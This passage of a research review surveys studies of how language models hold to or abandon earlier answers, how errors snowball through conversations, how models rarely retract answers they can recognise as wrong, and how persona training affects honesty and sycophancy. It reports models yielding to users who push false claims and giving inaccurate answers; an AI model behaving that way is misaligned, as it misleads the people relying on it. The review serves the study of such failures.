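The experiment shows that models make claims in one context that they reject in another. It doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier answer, since the second conversation also asked a simpler question. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating this effect in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* by asking the same question twice. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then chose again with its first answer either visible or hidden.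 In some versions it also received advice from an imaginary second model. It changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden.

Some of the changes in the hidden condition were probably random, since the model couldn't see its first answer. Many of the answers it kept were also correct. But when it could see its earlier answer and received no advice, it never changed that answer, so it must have kept wrong answers as well as right ones.

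Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. If a model is 70 per cent sure of an answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 50 per cent. The models did not follow this rule, and opposing advice changed their confidence much more than supporting advice did. A chat model can therefore stand by an error until someone objects, but an objection can make it abandon a correct answer just as readily.

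Later work suggests that an error can spread through a conversation even when the model still has the evidence against it. *MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can interpret images on 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs. A misleading premise enters in the third turn, and later questions build on it. Accuracy fell sharply in the third to fifth turns and recovered significantly in the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The models had evidently relied more on the false history than on the image. But the test mixes errors in the model's replies with pressure from a misleading user, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from a tendency to stay consistent.

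It may also be inaccurate to say that models "defend" their errors. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied wrong answers that three small models could identify as wrong in a separate conversation. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton" but say, when asked separately, that she was born elsewhere. When the researchers let the models continue after giving such an answer, they took it back in at most 26 per cent of cases.

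They then trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's activations whether the model was treating a statement as true. The models tended to keep answers they were treating as true at that moment, even when their stored knowledge contradicted those answers. Shifting the activations towards "false" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of their answers, including many correct ones. This suggests that the models had failed to apply their knowledge to what they had just written, rather than knowingly covering up a mistake.

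### Training for character and accuracy together

A persona can include the sentence "I say so when I find I was wrong", which makes admitting a mistake in character. A judge that compares replies with the persona should then accept the admission, but one that compares replies with each other would still penalise the contradiction. A developer could fix this by having the judge penalise only contradictions that the model doesn't openly acknowledge.

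Training can make models retract their answers more often. Zhang and colleagues proposed fine-tuning on examples in which a wrong answer is followed by an apology and the right answer. Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version, in which each answer is followed by a statement that it is or isn't correct. On new questions of the same kind, the share of wrong answers the model retracted rose from 26 to 85 per cent in one test and from 15 to 90 per cent in another. In the first test, though, 22 per cent of its retractions were of correct answers, up from 10 per cent. The researchers also found that the model's internal representation of what was true had become more accurate, so the training had changed more than its wording.

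Describing a character as honest may not be enough to make a model truthful. When Maiya and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to be a character who tells hard truths, it became less truthful on TruthfulQA. A description of candour teaches a model how to speak, but not which answers are wrong. Yang and Jia's examples did mark the wrong answers, though their model had no persona.

The second half of Shi and colleagues' study comes closest to a joint experiment. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of task as their tests. One version used a warm tone throughout. The other used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a professional tone for medicine and safety, a warm tone for emotional support, and a firm tone for users who wanted agreement with a false claim. The table again averages the changes over three models, in percentage points except in the last row.

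| Test | Warm throughout | Tone adapted to subject |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −15.0 | +2.0 |
| Resisting sycophancy | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Empathy in counselling (CounselBench score) | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Both versions lost far less accuracy than the models trained on ChatGPT conversations. The adapted tone was much better for honesty but slightly worse on two of the three factual tests. With the adapted tone, sycophancy remained a severe problem, and even the best of these models resisted it in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Neither version became more empathetic on average on the counselling test, but a separate set of evaluators rated the warm version the most empathetic in 17 of 18 comparisons.

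Shi and colleagues conclude that adapting the tone improves both empathy and reliability, but these averages only partly support that. The second experiment also had no neutral-tone version, so the smaller losses could come from training on tasks that resemble the tests rather than from the tone.

Reinforcement learning can combine the aims more directly, because a reward can include a score for each. CRPO's developers report that their role-playing method improved both. Shi and colleagues tried a reward for empathy that also covered length and general quality. In a single run with Qwen2.5 7B, empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell. They leave to future work a reward that scores both empathy and correctness, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for warm models.
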